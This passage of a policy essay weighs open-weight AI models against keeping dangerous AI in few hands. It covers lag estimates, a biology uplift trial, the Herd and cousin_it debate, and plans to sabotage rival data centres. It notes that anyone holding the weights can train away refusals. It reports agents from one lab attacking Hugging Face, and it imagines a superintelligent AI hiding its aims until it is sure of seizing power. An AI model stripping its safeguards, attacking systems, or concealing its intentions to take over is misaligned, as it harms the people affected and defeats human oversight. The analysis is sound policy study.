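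American government control is more stable than it is trustworthy. Few organisations could overturn it, and it has survived many changes of leader. But its AI policy depends heavily on who holds office. In 2026, according to one federal court, the administration unlawfully punished a company, though another court let it keep the power it had used. Congress could partly fix this by narrowing FASCSA and writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. OpenAI says it would support legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

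Better American laws would still give little say to most of the people American AI affects. Someone in Kenya or Brazil can't vote for the American president, and a treaty or trade deal gives them only indirect influence. Many people outside the United States can't remove their own governments either. For people abroad, moving control of AI from a company in San Francisco to an administration in Washington replaces one foreign holder with another, and a model they can download and run themselves may seem safer to depend on.

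## Open weights: capability in everyone's hands

Someone in Kenya who has downloaded a capable model can keep using it whatever a company in San Francisco or an official in Washington decides. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable downloadable models come from China. Americans use them too. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it uses Alibaba's models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The investigators, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee, reported that much of this use is hard to track. That appeals to people who want independence from companies and governments, but it worries people who fear misuse.

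### What a download contains

People with suitable hardware can run and modify a downloaded model, and they can keep their questions and documents private because nothing has to leave their machines. The developer still withholds its training data and training code, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. For this reason, The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from *open-source* ones in the traditional sense, which come with the materials for studying and rebuilding them.

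To build the next generation of models, a person would also need thousands of advanced chips and researchers who know how to use them. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to compete with the leading laboratories. Today, he says, people can use an open model but can't improve on it.

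People who download an open-weight model can improve it for particular jobs. Cursor, a coding company that now belongs to SpaceX, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot had published, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But Cursor still depended on Moonshot or another developer for the underlying model.

The largest open models are also too big for most people to run at home. At one byte per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, takes up about 30 gigabytes and just fits on a top consumer graphics card. A model with two trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes and needs more than 60 such cards. Most people who want to use a model that large have to rent access from a company with servers, which controls the copy and could refuse to run it for them. They are still freer than the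 customers of a closed model, because they can take their work to another host.

Open weights spread some kinds of power more than others. They give many people a cheap source of skilled work and advice that no single company controls. They do much less to spread power over further AI research. If AI systems come to do most of that research, a hobbyist could put a downloaded model to work on it, but a company with a hundred thousand chips could run far more copies and test far more ideas.

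### Why safeguards come off and copies stay out

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, run separate software that blocks suspicious questions and answers, look for patterns of misuse, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. When a developer publishes the weights, only the trained refusals go with them. The developer produced those refusals by adjusting the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Training a model to refuse also tends to leave the underlying knowledge in place, so the model can still produce the answers it was trained to withhold. Hedlin writes that users can often remove the safeguards easily.

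Nobody can undo the release either. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can delete the file from its website and publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers or make anyone install the correction. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that governments can still act at a few chokepoints even after the developer has lost control.

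A company can switch off a closed model. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality. Anthropic could not practically enforce this on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, The Next Web reports. The shutdown would have been a valuable safeguard if either model had been dangerous, but it would also have given a hospital in Brazil that depended on one of them a good reason to use a model that nobody can switch off.

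### The case for openness

The main political argument for open weights is independence. Alexander calls them the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, and thinks they could determine whether people become "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". A citizen with her own copy can ask it about her government, or about the company that trained it, without either seeing the question. No executive can change its instructions overnight. A ruler who wanted to take these models from the public would have to search millions of computers, which is much harder than pressuring three companies.

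Users who run their own copy of an open model are free of the developer's control, and nobody can switch the copy off, but it may still pass on the slant of the developer or its government. Developers in China have to follow Beijing's content rules. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was.

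Outside researchers can examine an open model far more closely than one they can only question through a website. This could help them find a secret loyalty, but they can't yet read a model's aims from its weights. The congressional report also warns that Chinese models may behave in ways ordinary evaluations miss.

Any company with servers can sell access to an open-weight model, and the Manhattan Institute explains that competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. This also limits what the owners of closed models can charge, even to customers who don't use open models.

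People may also need a capable model to defend themselves. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. The safeguards on closed models therefore hindered a company that a closed model was attacking. This is one case, and closed developers could fix the problem by approving more defenders in advance. But a small company often learns that it needs approval only after an attack has begun.

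### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 that month, which came close to the best American models, started a political fight in the United States over open weights, and some officials considered restrictions. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, among them Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, published a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed it over the weekend, although both mostly sell closed models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

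The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone relied on a few closed models, a failure in one could affect everybody. They add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

Many of the signatories would also profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and many of the smaller signatories build products on models they didn't have to train. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence about safety, though the signatories' interests don't make their arguments wrong.

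Anthropic did not sign. Critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business, and on 27 July Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei said it had never advocated one. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not address misuse, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Instead of a ban, he supported keeping powerful chips out of China, stopping industrial-scale *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

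He also rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wants tests before release to settle the question.

Alexander finds this position ambiguous. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so a company that supports only harmless open models may soon support very few. A mandatory test is ambiguous in the same way if the law doesn't specify what happens to a model that fails. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, considers the cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

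On 4 August, White House officials told American developers that its voluntary testing programme would exclude open models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, so the government would test only models whose owners could still withdraw them.

### How far behind open models are

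Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' scores on many tests into its Capabilities Index. Open models' lag behind closed ones is roughly the time an open model takes to match a closed model's score. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* puts Epoch's June 2026 figure at about four months and says the lag held steady through the first half of the year. Hedlin reports that in July the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber capabilities alone. Alexander uses about six months for AI in general.

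These estimates have limits. A single index averages over many skills, so an open model could be level with the frontier in mathematics and a year behind in biology. A model trained on a closed model's outputs may match it on familiar tests but do worse on unfamiliar work. Like the public rankings, both estimates leave out models that companies use only internally, so the gap between open models and the best existing systems is probably wider.

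Four to seven months gives defenders little time. Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model was good at finding flaws in software. If the institute's range applied to Mythos, an open model would match it between August and November. A large company can repair its main systems in that time, but many hospitals and town councils run software that nobody has updated for years.

The lag also depends on policy. Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the frontier with far fewer chips than they would otherwise need. If American companies learned to prevent it, open models might fall further behind. If one leading company made the commercial decision to publish its best model, the lag could disappear immediately.

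### What harm open models have done

Criminals use open models. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This doesn't show how much the model helped, since the hackers might have managed with older tools. The best-documented AI attack of the year, on Hugging Face, came from closed models that their own developer was running.

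Evidence on biological weapons is thinner, because attacks are rare and researchers can't ethically test the whole process. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that appeared in February 2026, came closest to doing so. It assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or ordinary internet access alone. Their laboratory tasks together resembled producing a virus. About 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. This difference was far from statistically significant, so the trial detected no benefit from AI on its primary measure.

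Only about four people in one group and five in the other finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having either hindered the novices somewhat or more than doubled their chances of success.

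The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The participants worked in the summer of 2025. If open models are about four months behind, they had caught up with the systems used in the trial by the end of that year, and developers have since released several better generations. By October 2026 nobody had published a comparable trial with newer models. The result is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but little evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

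### Ten holders or a million

If each of *n* holders independently causes a catastrophe with probability *p* in a given year, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which rises as *n* grows. Nobody knows the real values of *n* and *p*.

| Number of holders | Chance that each causes a catastrophe in a year | Attempts that defences stop | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
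|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | None | 9.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | None | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90 in 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 in 100 | 1% |

In this example, each member of the public is ten thousand times safer than each of the ten powerful holders, but a million of them together are ten times as dangerous as the ten. If defences stop nine in ten of the public's attempts and none of the holders', the two arrangements are about equally dangerous. With better defences, wide distribution becomes the safer choice. People who want to keep the most dangerous capability in few hands usually doubt that such defences will arrive in time.

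The result depends heavily on the guess about individuals. If the chance for each person is one in ten million, the risk from a million holders is 9.5 percent without any defences. If the chance for each person is one in a hundred thousand, a catastrophe within the year is almost certain. Surveys and crime statistics can't show which guess is closer, because such a catastrophe has never happened.

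The formula also treats attempts as independent. In practice attackers learn from each other, and a defence that used to stop 99 attempts in 100 may stop far fewer once someone publishes a way around it. The catastrophes on each side may also differ. A few holders might establish a dictatorship that lasts for generations, while a lone attacker is more likely to cause deaths from which a free society could recover, though a bad enough pandemic would be an exception.

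### Attack and defence

The **offence-defence balance** is how hard it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. It differs between fields, so it gives no single answer about open weights.

A model that can find a security flaw can usually help fix it. A software company can search its own code before release, with full access that outsiders lack, and send the fix to millions of machines. But an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has left unfixed. Better AI might therefore help well-run companies and hurt organisations that are slow to install fixes.

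Open weights look riskier in biology. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Giving everyone the same model would not give them the means to make vaccines. But an attacker needs practical skill as well as instructions, and most of the novices in the trial did not get far.

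The argument that good people with AI will stop bad people with AI may hold for software but not for biological viruses. A rule that treats all open models alike will be too strict for software or too lax for biology.

### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander thinks open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but he would wait for this to become clear rather than spend effort on a ban now. He argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, so campaigners should demand action in advance only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. A superintelligent AI planning to seize power is such a case, because it would try to hide its intentions until it was sure of winning.

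Hacking doesn't meet it, he says, because criminals would do billions of dollars of damage and the government would act long before the internet collapsed. On bioterrorism, he notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and predicts that after an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that kills two people, "the government will go into panic mode and ban everything".

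Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack while AI was only a little help. To illustrate with invented numbers, if AI's boost to attackers doubled every two months, it would take about nine doublings, or a year and a half, to go from making them twice as effective to a thousand times as effective. If serious attempts came once every three years on average, there would be a 61 percent chance of none during that time, and the first one could be enormous. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. Both replies are plausible, but a wrong guess could kill millions of people.

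A government ban after the first disaster could stop the next release, but copies already in circulation, including the attacker's, would still work. Officials might not learn that AI had been involved, because a model on a private computer leaves no records with its developer. Alexander's plan would work much better for closed models, which a company can switch off quickly.

The government's reaction is also less certain than he suggests. The White House exempted open models from its tests two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. This is a reason to doubt that one alarming incident will be enough to trigger the reaction he predicts, though it isn't a direct test because OpenAI's models were closed.

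His political judgment is stronger. The coalition for open weights includes most of the technology industry, and a campaign for a pre-emptive ban would probably lose and use up goodwill that safety advocates need elsewhere. He also thinks people who want to avoid depending on companies deserve a chance to show that wide access can work. That argument supports leaving today's open models alone. It is a weaker reason to do nothing about biological threats, because a government could fund defences now without banning anything.

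### Defences that need no gatekeeper

Vitalik Buterin, who named the three fears of Big Business, Big Government and Big Mob, proposed a way to reduce the third without increasing the other two. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called for speeding up technologies that favour defence, which he calls d/acc, for "defensive acceleration". He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent while local governments kept much of the power. He argues that people have less need of a strong protector where defence is easy.

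Some of the technologies are ordinary. Better ventilation and air filters would slow the spread of any airborne disease, whether natural or artificial. Software mathematically proven to be free of certain faults would give an AI hacker fewer flaws to find. These defences make a larger share of attempts to cause harm fail, and they work without giving anyone the power to decide who is trustworthy enough to own a model.

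These defences are slow and expensive, though. A developer can publish a model in a day, while refitting schools and offices takes many years. Each building owner pays the full cost of clean air but gets only part of the benefit, so governments would probably have to pay or set standards. Some defences, such as stockpiling vaccines, also need a central organiser. Air filters don't protect people from a government that uses AI to arrest its opponents, so people also need the courts and elections that Buterin's technologies allow for.

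### Removing knowledge and releasing in stages

Developers can also make an open model less dangerous before they publish it by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The model then never learns that material, so someone who strips away its refusals has less to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological threats. The resulting models resisted later retraining on that subject much better than models with ordinary safeguards, with little loss of ability elsewhere. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the question.

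Chinese developers have begun to do something similar with hacking. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, calls removing hacking material from training a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. Attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge, so the next victim in Hugging Face's position might find the open model less useful. The Chinese companies say they have also improved their models' defensive skills, and independent testers will have to check how well these can be separated from offensive ones.

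With *tiered release*, a developer publishes weaker models and keeps the strongest closed. Meta now does this. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that the company published Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed, and that its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security as one of the reasons. The Manhattan Institute proposes a way to make such releases more predictable. Developers would get the legal permission they want to cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would publish capable open models on a schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

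Tiered release makes the lag a deliberate policy. The public gets most of the benefit of each generation some months later, and developers use those months to discover what the model can do. The delay does little good unless defenders use it too, so developers also need *staged access*, which gives selected defenders a capability before everyone else. Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to chosen organisations for defensive work.

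Somebody has to choose those organisations, which brings back the gatekeeper that open weights were supposed to remove. A company could favour its customers, and a government could exclude its critics. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help. A fixed end date for the restriction would also help, at least for cyber capabilities, where defences can catch up, but no delay would be long enough for a capability that permanently favours attackers.

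### New rules since October

The most important new rules come from China, whose commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026 to require an export licence for the weights of large models. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a model would need a licence if its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities. The proposal would also ban exports of some AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure or government systems.

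According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing needed to reach it. Only four had crossed the second. The third is vague enough to cover many models, because the draft doesn't specify who would rank them and counts narrow measures such as training efficiency.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not cover models that people have already downloaded. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Since 16 October, exporters have also had to register the listed technologies with the commerce ministry. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open releases within a week, according to a state-linked account in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's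 *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal.

American rules deal mainly with China and hardly at all with openness. An order that became public in October keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems. The congressional report of 20 November recommends extending this to all Chinese models in federal systems and to sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. It also recommends a national programme to produce American open models. A bill with a similar aim advanced in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that rent substantial computing to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues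 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This rule makes training harder for Chinese developers, so it may affect the future of open models more than any rule about the weights.

In the European Union, open-source models are exempt from some of the AI Act's paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. This at least makes the duties depend on what the model can do, but it gives Europeans little protection against a dangerous model published elsewhere.

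### Who decides on the next release

Once people have downloaded a model, no election, coup or change of chief executive can take back every copy. But as AI improves, an old model loses much of its value as a counterweight to companies and governments, so the public depends on somebody to publish a new one.

Only a few companies can do that, and several have become more reluctant. Meta was the best-known champion of open weights until April 2026, when it released its first closed model. Alibaba published the weights of earlier Qwen models but withheld those of its latest flagship. Mistral in France still publishes large models. Several Chinese companies do too, but only for as long as their investors and Beijing find it useful. The congressional report describes open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says the money-making stage has begun.

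Access to frontier-level open models is much less stable than it looks, because it depends on decisions by the same executives and governments whose power it is supposed to limit. It also does little for people harmed by a misused model, who can vote out a government or sue a company but may never find out who ran the copy that hurt them.

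## The case for keeping the most dangerous capability in few hands

Some people who support open weights today think developers will have to stop publishing their best models once those models become dangerous enough. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, would leave current open models alone, and probably the next generation too. But when AI can invent new weapons or build better AI, he argues, everyone will be safer if very few people control it. His argument has five steps:

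1. Some future AI will be able to produce a decisive weapon, or to produce better AI that can.
2. If many people hold such AI, sooner or later one of them will use it that way.
3. Only two things could prevent this: keeping the AI in few hands, or watching closely what everybody does with it.
4. Whoever ran such surveillance would have enormous power over everyone else.
5. Power will therefore end up in few hands either way, and it is safer to limit the number of holders before a catastrophe than after one.

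The second step depends on how many people hold the capability, because a million fairly harmless people can together be more dangerous than ten powerful ones. The other steps need separate support.

### Bostrom's black ball

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the general form of the argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one mainly through luck. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to make without a state's resources. If physics had allowed anyone to build one from metal, glass and a battery, a few people in each large city might have been enough to end city life.

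Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point become extremely likely to be devastated, unless people leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Stabilising such a world would in general take far stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he accepts that a tyrant could use such a system.

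Bostrom also describes black balls that only powerful states could use, such as a weapon that strongly rewards striking first. Two holders are enough to cause that kind of catastrophe. So keeping a capability in few hands protects people from lone attackers but not from war between the holders, unless there is only one holder or some authority over all of them.

Herd applied similar reasoning to AI in 2024. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI, unlike a bomb, could be used to invent many weapons and to build better AI. He described the result as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, in which the first to hide, improve their system and attack probably wins. He thought a handful of governments could coexist this way for a while, but not indefinitely.

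A commenter noticed a tension in this argument. If the first attack is decisive, the first holder should also find it easy to stop anyone else from building such AI, and an attacker would probably fail in a world where stopping others is too hard. One answer is that an attack could succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so a cautious first holder might hold back and leave the attempt to someone worse.

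### How much watching it would take

Herd returned to the subject in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), a written debate with the LessWrong author cousin_it. They exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over a month and still disagreed when they published their final statements.

cousin_it rejects the first step. The ability to threaten the whole world is a moving target, he argues, because everyone else's technology improves too. Somebody else's AI could find a cure for a virus made in a basement, and a police drone could shoot down an assassin's. Herd's side replies that defence would have to win in every field, including fields nobody has thought of yet, while attackers need only one exception. The virus is cousin_it's weakest example, because an AI model can't manufacture a vaccine. His case is better for software and drones. The first step is therefore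 plausible for biology and uncertain elsewhere.

The third and fourth steps depend on how much hardware dangerous AI needs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that training a frontier model takes huge, visible and expensive data centres. Many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore supervise a few sites without watching everyone. Belfield describes one method, much less intrusive than Bostrom's tags, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to a chip at random. If the answer comes late, the chip may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing.

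Controlling access to computing power may also stop working. Belfield accepts that his plans would lose much of their appeal if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train across scattered machines. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. A system that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. Inspectors would have to cover more and smaller sites each year, eventually including ordinary offices.

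There are already some signs that controlling AI through computing limits will be difficult. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny. By ChinaTalk's count, a joint limit at that level would have missed every Chinese model in October 2026, even Kimi K3. For now, the need for large data centres gives governments a chance to control dangerous AI without a panopticon. Herd's dilemma would become serious if the amount of hardware needed fell faster than defences improved.

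### Whether secure power improves people

More unusually, Herd claims that rule by one person with superintelligent AI would probably turn out well. He thinks competition for power has made past rulers worse. They feared that a rival would kill them and their families, they relied on flatterers, and they took wealth from their subjects because they needed it. A ruler whose AI obeyed him perfectly would be safe from rivals, could get the truth by asking the AI, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself. Herd argues that because most people feel more goodwill than malice towards others, most rulers would become better people over decades or centuries of security.

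Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent if one powerful person gains control of superintelligence and keeps it for as long as he wants. He gives a 1 to 10 percent chance that the person would be "truly horrible" and the outcome similarly bad. Herd admits that he is very uncertain and that psychological research supports his view only indirectly. He would prefer to slow or pause AI development. He would also be undecided between few holders and many if misalignment were not a concern. Misalignment favors few holders because more developers mean more chances that one of them builds a system nobody controls.

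Herd's two ranges leave almost no room for a mediocre future, because he doubts that anyone would stick with one forever. They also depend on a generous definition of "good". He counts a future as fairly good if the ruler has locked in some set of traditional values and everyone is happy. Someone whose religion or way of life had disappeared under those values might disagree that this future is good.

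The people who win a contest for power are also unlikely to be typical. Herd thinks that fewer than one person in a hundred is sadistic towards most others, but that such people are more common among the powerful. If they are 1 percent of the population and five times as likely as others to win, they will be nearly 5 percent of winners. That is within Herd's range, so he has allowed for some selection. But he assumes a single ruler who doesn't age. If control passed through ten rulers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being sadistic, the chance of getting at least one sadist would be 40 percent, and that ruler might never give up power.

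Honest advice may not reach the ruler either. cousin_it expects rulers to choose a yes-man AI, citing the American government's demand that Anthropic's models not restrict it. That dispute was about what the military could do with a model, not whether it would give only praise, but it does show a government rejecting limits on an obedient system. Herd replies that a very capable AI is unlikely to flatter anyone by accident, and that a ruler who asked for flattery would remember asking for it. But many leaders have knowingly surrounded themselves with flatterers and seem to have got used to it.

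Commenters on the debate doubt that comfort makes people better. One suggests that a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, and never meets a difficulty unless he requests one, might not grow into a wise adult. Another points out that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a secure ruler might try to control culture to be admired. Herd agrees that this is a concern but thinks the easiest way to win people's good opinion would be to give them good lives.

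History can't settle the matter. cousin_it's main example is King Leopold II, who treated Belgians, who had some power over him, well and the Congolese, who had none, horribly. Herd answers that Leopold wanted the profits from rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need to exploit anyone. But as cousin_it notes, the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and that did not protect them. Herd is right that no past ruler had the security he describes. This weakens the historical evidence against him, but it also leaves him with no cases to support a figure as high as 90 percent.

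Even if Herd's estimates are right, nobody could correct the ruler's mistakes. Herd himself lists the risk that a basically good person makes a huge moral error and never reverses it. This arrangement could be extremely stable, but people would have to accept a 1 to 10 percent chance of horror with no remedy.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, objects to the whole approach. In *All Watched Over*, Barak (2026) argues that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a safety-conscious laboratory or a well-behaved AI. He says governments have often cited threats to justify taking away people's freedoms. Some threats were real, including Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and the terrorists the NSA was tracking when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance, but he thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it. He credits American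 success to checks and balances rather than wise presidents, and doubts that people can reach a decentralised future by centralised means.

Neither spies nor terrorists could have killed most of humanity, so Barak's examples are weak evidence about a weapon that could. His advice to be empirical about risks also works badly if we can't recover from the first failure. His last point is stronger, because people who hand over power "for now" need some way to take it back, and whoever held decisive AI would not have to return it.

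The two debaters agree more than their titles suggest. Herd later wrote that he was mainly warning against giving everyone AI capable of a takeover, while cousin_it was warning against putting an elite in charge of it. Herd thinks people should do neither if they have the choice.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

It would be hard to put the most dangerous capability in few hands peacefully, even if everyone agreed that this was safest, because each government would want to hold it itself. Herd wrote in 2024 that the first holder would probably have to break into rival projects, sabotage them, and then monitor the world for new ones. He warned that this could fail or lead to nuclear war.

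The United States faced a similar choice between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. It proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic materials and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept the controls while America still had the bombs. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it agree. American leaders did not do so, and the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

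*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025, predicts that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that rivals would face subjugation if the bid succeeded and a disaster if the state lost control of its system. A rival could begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the major powers.

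"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes combining the threat of sabotage between rival states with controls on chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. This plan leaves the capability with a few states and tries to stop any one of them from gaining sole control of it. The paper opposes a government crash programme to reach superintelligence first, because it would invite sabotage by rivals.

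The deterrent works only if rivals notice a bid in time. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are doing. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence service might easily miss the moment when a company's AI began improving itself. The service might also mistake an ordinary training run for a threat and attack it.

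The stakes also differ from those of nuclear deterrence. If a successful monopoly is worth 10 to a government and losing its data centres is a loss of 1, an attempt is worth making unless rivals have more than a 10 in 11 chance of stopping it, or about 91 percent. If a nuclear attack would gain 1 and retaliation would mean a loss of 10, a chance of retaliation above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, is enough to deter the attack. These numbers are invented, but they show why a threat to destroy data centres has to be far more reliable than a threat to destroy cities. Rivals could threaten more than data centres, but that would increase the risk of war, which the deterrent is supposed to prevent.

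Sabotage may also only delay a programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran had many more running a few years later. A state that expected such attacks would hide its data centres or build them underground.

Defenders of the idea can reply that rivals don't need certainty. A government that thinks its project may contain foreign spies and corrupted code will be more cautious, and quiet sabotage is much less provocative than bombing. That seems right, and it makes an open race for monopoly less attractive. But the threat of sabotage doesn't protect citizens from their own governments. A foreign power has a strong reason to stop a bid for world dominance and much less reason to stop a president who uses AI only to end elections at home.

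### A limit agreed by Washington and Beijing

Inspections could achieve some of what sabotage would, with less danger. In principle, the United States and China could agree that neither would train systems above a certain level without the other's knowledge, and could jointly keep the necessary chips from everyone else. Both might prefer this to a race that ends in sabotage or in a system nobody controls. The commitment problem applies here too, since each side would have to trust the other to keep to the limit after gaining an advantage.

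Official talks between the United States and China began with little trust. At the first dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted an end to export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

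On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

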